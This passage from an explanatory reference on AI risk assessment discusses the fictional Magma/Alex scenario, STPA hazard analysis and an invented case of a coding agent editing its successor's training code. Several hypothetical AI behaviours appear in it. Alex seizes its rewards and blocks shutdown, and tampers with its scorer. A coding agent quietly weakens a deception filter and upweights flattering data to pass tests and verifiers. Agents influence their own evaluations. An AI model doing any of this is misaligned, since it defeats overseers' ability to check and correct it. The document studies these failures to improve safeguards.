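A reader can follow the vault example from training to failure, which is rare among examples in this field. But the example is hypothetical, and both the predictor and the people in it are deliberately simplified to reason with a network of linked probabilities. Christiano doubts that a method which fails for simple reasoning would work for complicated reasoning. A failure in the simple case is a good reason to reject a method meant to work in every case, but it is less useful to a company deciding about one real system, because a counterexample doesn't show how often the failure would occur.

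### Alex at Magma

Another approach is to keep the story fixed and try different proposals against it. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the vault report, wrote a suitable story. A fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex, which sees a screen and operates a mouse and keyboard. Alex first learns to imitate people, and then gets rewards when people approve of its work on many kinds of tasks. It behaves well in the laboratory, so Magma connects it to the internet to speed up science. Alex understands its situation well enough to take control of its rewards and prevent anyone from stopping it.

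In 2022, one researcher used this story to test two proposals. One was to filter deception out of Alex's internal activity, and the other was to reward Alex for following a large charter of written moral principles.

Magma sets up the charter by collecting principles from many sources, with a lot of repetition, and automatically writing the opposite of each one. A language model then reads a record of what Alex did and estimates whether the principles or their opposites follow more naturally from it, and Alex gets a higher reward if the principles do. Magma also removes part of the charter in a sealed test environment to see whether the remaining principles still prevent the same violations. If they don't, it adds more principles in that area.

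The researcher then looked for ways Alex could get round this. If Alex judges its own actions, it might learn to see moral principles in harmful behaviour. A separate judge would be harder to corrupt, but it would have quirks that Alex could exploit. Alex might also tamper with the computer that calculates the score. Magma could run several copies and compare them, but Alex might compromise them all at once.

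People might also approve of something the charter forbids. The researcher suggested combining the two rewards in a way that penalises large differences, for example with a geometric mean. If Alex scores 100 for human approval and 1 for morality, the ordinary average is 50.5 but the geometric mean is only 10, so Alex has less incentive to behave this way. The geometric mean doesn't help if Alex can raise the morality score by fooling the judge.

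The researcher acknowledged two weaknesses of the approach. First, a proposal that does well against one story may fail in a way the story doesn't include. A larger set of stories, each covering a broad type of failure, might reduce this problem. Second, the test has no objective score, so the result depends on what the tester believes about AI risk and how inventive they are. The researcher still found the exercise useful because they had to work out exactly how Magma would apply each proposal. They also thought that rough results could help people decide which ideas deserve more attention.

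Most of the failures the researcher found came with a suggested repair, but nobody tested the repairs. Alex's task in the story, "speed up science", is also too broad to give the charter's judge anything definite to check. If Alex were instead testing whether a drug damages the liver, a critic could ask what happens when it enters a false measurement in a spreadsheet. The false number would look like a true one, so the judge would probably find that the record fits a principle of honesty.

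In 2022, Holden Karnofsky also wrote a plan for Magma, the same fictional company. A shared setting makes proposals easier to compare, but if many people design their plans for Magma, those plans are more likely to fit one story too closely.

### How safety engineers look for hazards

Safety engineers begin by describing the system and its surroundings. Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In the metro tunnel, groundwater is a hazard, and the pumps stopping during a flood is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how often that would happen and how badly it would hurt the passengers.

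Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they can't, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. The person responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the risk that remains. British safety regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows that person to stop reducing the risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

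Feakins and colleagues think alignment researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another paper defines catastrophic harm as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal would become a hazard only when the damage reached that level. Engineers have good reason to record such a fault earlier, because it can be trivial in a shopping assistant and deadly in a power station.

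They also warn against "paper safety", where a document merely confirms that everything is fine. Alignment researchers can reasonably answer that their sketches are openly unfinished and that they wrote them partly to find the gaps, but this doesn't defend a company that uses a sketch to justify a release.

As a case study, Feakins and colleagues diagrammed a better argument. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in its operating context. They examine the danger that the model might give people dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the danger that it might be deceptively aligned, meaning roughly that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards.

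The weapons branch is easier to follow. The training data contains information about such weapons, and the dataset is too large for developers to remove all of that information. They filter out what they can, then use human feedback to train the model not to share what it learned anyway. This training is imperfect, so they also teach the model to recall safety rules before it answers. After release, they limit some kinds of access to people whose identity they know, and monitor what the model writes. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as the model flattering users more because of the human feedback.

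This order is helpful, and it starts well before release. But the case study leaves the results blank, saying that filtering the data leads to "an X% decrease" in harmful answers and that testers take "over X hours" to break the safeguards. It also leaves the operating context blank, giving a critical transport system and public access over the internet as possible examples. Fifty hours might be enough protection for one of these and far too little for the other. Feakins and colleagues left these blanks for developers to fill in, so their case study names grave dangers and suitable controls but doesn't follow a task.

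### Recent hazard analyses of frontier AI

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers use in aviation and other dangerous industries.

STPA has four stages. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Third, they go through every command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. For example, if the command is to shut down an AI agent if it leaks secret code, staff might fail to give it, give it when nothing is wrong, give it after the code has leaked, or keep the agent switched off for too long. Finally, analysts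 look for the causes of these problems.

Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. The evidence is a demonstration on paper, but Mylius also cites a Google pilot study in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of the company's services. According to the study, finding them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

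Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study an AI agent that writes code inside the company that built it. They based their imaginary company on public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, restricted access and human review of code. They still found eight hazards. In one, the agent works faster than people can detect and stop a problem. In another, it influences the tests people use to evaluate it.

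They also describe four ways in which good safeguards can gradually weaken:

- Exceptions to the rules accumulate and reviewers get busier, so all the safeguards become weaker at the same time.
- The company switches to a new model but keeps the monitoring it had adjusted for the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation of a change together with the code, and check whether the code matches it instead of forming their own view.

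All of this can happen without any part of the system failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about losses in general.

Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the hazards or estimate their probabilities, because they had no data from inside a company. Their work is a good guide to what could go wrong, but it can't show whether a particular company's risk is acceptable.

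### An AI that changes its successor's training code

The following test, including its figures, was invented for this reference. An AI agent writes changes to the code that will train a company's next model and merges them into the version everyone uses. It merges 10,000 changes before training begins. Each change must pass automated tests, and a monitor looks at the agent's work about half an hour later. The company plans to use the new model to write the next round of training code.

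The hazard is the agent's access to the code. The hazardous event is that training begins while the code still contains a change that would make the next model seriously less safe. Before training starts, anyone who notices the change can undo it. Afterwards, the company has to retrain the model, which it will do only if someone finds the problem.

A failure story needs to specify a change the agent makes to the code. For example, the code might include a filter that removes training examples in which an AI successfully deceives its user. In the first version of the story, the agent deletes the filter. This version doesn't hold up, because an automated test checks that the filter works.

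In the second version, the agent makes the filter faster by having it read only the first 2,000 characters of each example. The automated tests all pass because they use short examples. In real examples the deception often comes later, so the filter misses it and the next model learns from it. The share of examples removed falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, which could reveal the problem, but the engineers expected a fall because another team has just cleaned the data. The monitor reads that the change is meant to save time, which is true. This story is plausible whether the agent is scheming or careless.

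#### A limit on the average error rate

The first proposal guarantees that at most 0.1 per cent of the agent's changes are harmful. Buhl and colleagues aim for a similar guarantee in their debate sketch, but only for low-stakes work, so they don't claim to cover this task.

With 10,000 changes, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means 10 harmful changes on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change is 1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 99.995 per cent. The shortened filter could be one of these harmful changes, and the agent would still be within its guarantee.

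| Harmful changes | Expected number in 10,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

To get the chance down to 1 per cent, the company needs an error rate of about one in a million, and evidence for that rate. Even if it tested the agent on 3 million changes and found no harmful ones, it could be only about 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a million. It would also have to recognise every harmful change in the test, including ones like the shortened filter.

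The errors may not be independent. An agent could behave perfectly in 99 projects out of 100 and make 1,000 harmful changes in the other one. It would still average 10 per project, but the chance that a given project contains any harmful change would be 1 per cent, instead of 99.995 per cent if the errors were independent. A scheming agent might behave this way if it acts only when it is confident of success. The company therefore can't tell from the guarantee whether it faces a nearly certain small failure or an unlikely but much larger one.

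A defender could reply that most harmful changes would not lead to a catastrophe. If only one in 1,000 would, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 1 per cent. This is a good reply if the company has evidence for that fraction, but a limit on the number of errors is not evidence for it.

The company could also stop all changes a month before training and have people review the code. If they find 99 per cent of the harmful changes, the chance that at least one remains is 9.5 per cent. This is a large improvement because mistakes still do little harm during that month, much as airlines make landings in clear weather before they land in fog. But reviewers may miss every harmful change of a particular type, so the real chance could be much higher.

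#### A formal specification

The second proposal uses a specification and a verifier, as in guaranteed safe AI. The agent may merge a change only with a proof that the new code meets the specification. One rule in the specification is that the filter must always remove exactly the same examples as before.

This stops the shortened filter, however convincing the agent's explanation is. The verifier can't prove the two filters equivalent, because they give different results for an example with deception after the first 2,000 characters. Repeated attempts at the same change would fail for the same reason.

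The breaker now has to describe a new way for the proposal to fail. The agent doubles the training weight of examples that users rated highly. The filter is unchanged, all the data is approved, and the proof is correct. But users often rate flattering answers highly, so the next model learns to agree with their mistakes.

The builder could add a rule that the next model must not flatter people more than the current one. But a verifier couldn't prove that a change follows this rule, because nobody has a mathematical description of training that would let it prove what a model will learn. The builder could instead require every change to leave the results of training exactly the same. The agent could then tidy the code and make some of it faster, but it couldn't improve the model. This requirement would also rule out some ordinary speedups, because they round numbers slightly differently.

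If the specification rules out nine of the ten expected harmful changes, one is left on average. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is still 63 per cent. That chance could be higher if the agent tries many versions of a change and keeps whichever passes.

#### Using both

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. The company could likewise require proofs for the filter, the access controls and the monitoring software, and rely on a low error rate and the month of review for everything else. The changed weights would still be a problem, because they are outside the specification and look reasonable to a reviewer. The company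 could train small models with and without the change and compare how much they flatter people, though a small model may not react as a large one would.

An STPA analysis also examines the command to stop training. If the monitor raises an alarm half an hour after the last merge, training may already have begun. Neither proposal specifies who may interrupt an expensive training run. Carlucci and colleagues found the same gap in the public documents they studied, which mention a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name anyone who holds it.

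The company might also replace the agent halfway through. If the old agent's error rate is 0.1 per cent and the new one's is 0.5 per cent, the expected number of harmful changes rises from 10 to 30. The first proposal's guarantee no longer applies unless someone measures the rate again. The second proposal handles this better, because the verifier checks each change no matter which agent wrote it.

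### Failures that nobody imagined

If a proposal survives a test like this, we know only that nobody found a failure. Christiano doesn't expect a literal proof of safety for his own method. He thinks the best outcome on paper would be convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to find a plausible story against them. Experiments could still reveal a problem that nobody had thought of.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is a bigger problem for AI than for older technologies. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI can do many different things in settings that nobody has fully described, and its mistakes may not look like mistakes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes listing every possible harm from AI systems as intractable, and instead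 organises the search for harms by the system's characteristics.

A systematic method helps analysts consider every command in their diagram, but not anything they left out. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 ways in which unsafe commands could arise, then grouped them into roughly 30 types. They warn that this could have skewed what they considered, and describe the result as a set of candidates rather than a complete list. Their method for finding the four kinds of gradual weakening also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, but a scheming agent would try to.

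The description of the setting may also be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and every later step of the analysis would then rely on that mistake.

The company with the coding agent could test some of this. It could secretly add 200 harmful changes to a copy of the code and count how many its tests, monitors and reviewers catch. If they miss 20, an assumption that they catch 99 per cent is clearly too optimistic. A better result would be less conclusive, because staff can include only the types of harm they have thought of. An agent may find others, as the agents did in Anthropic's weak-teacher trial.
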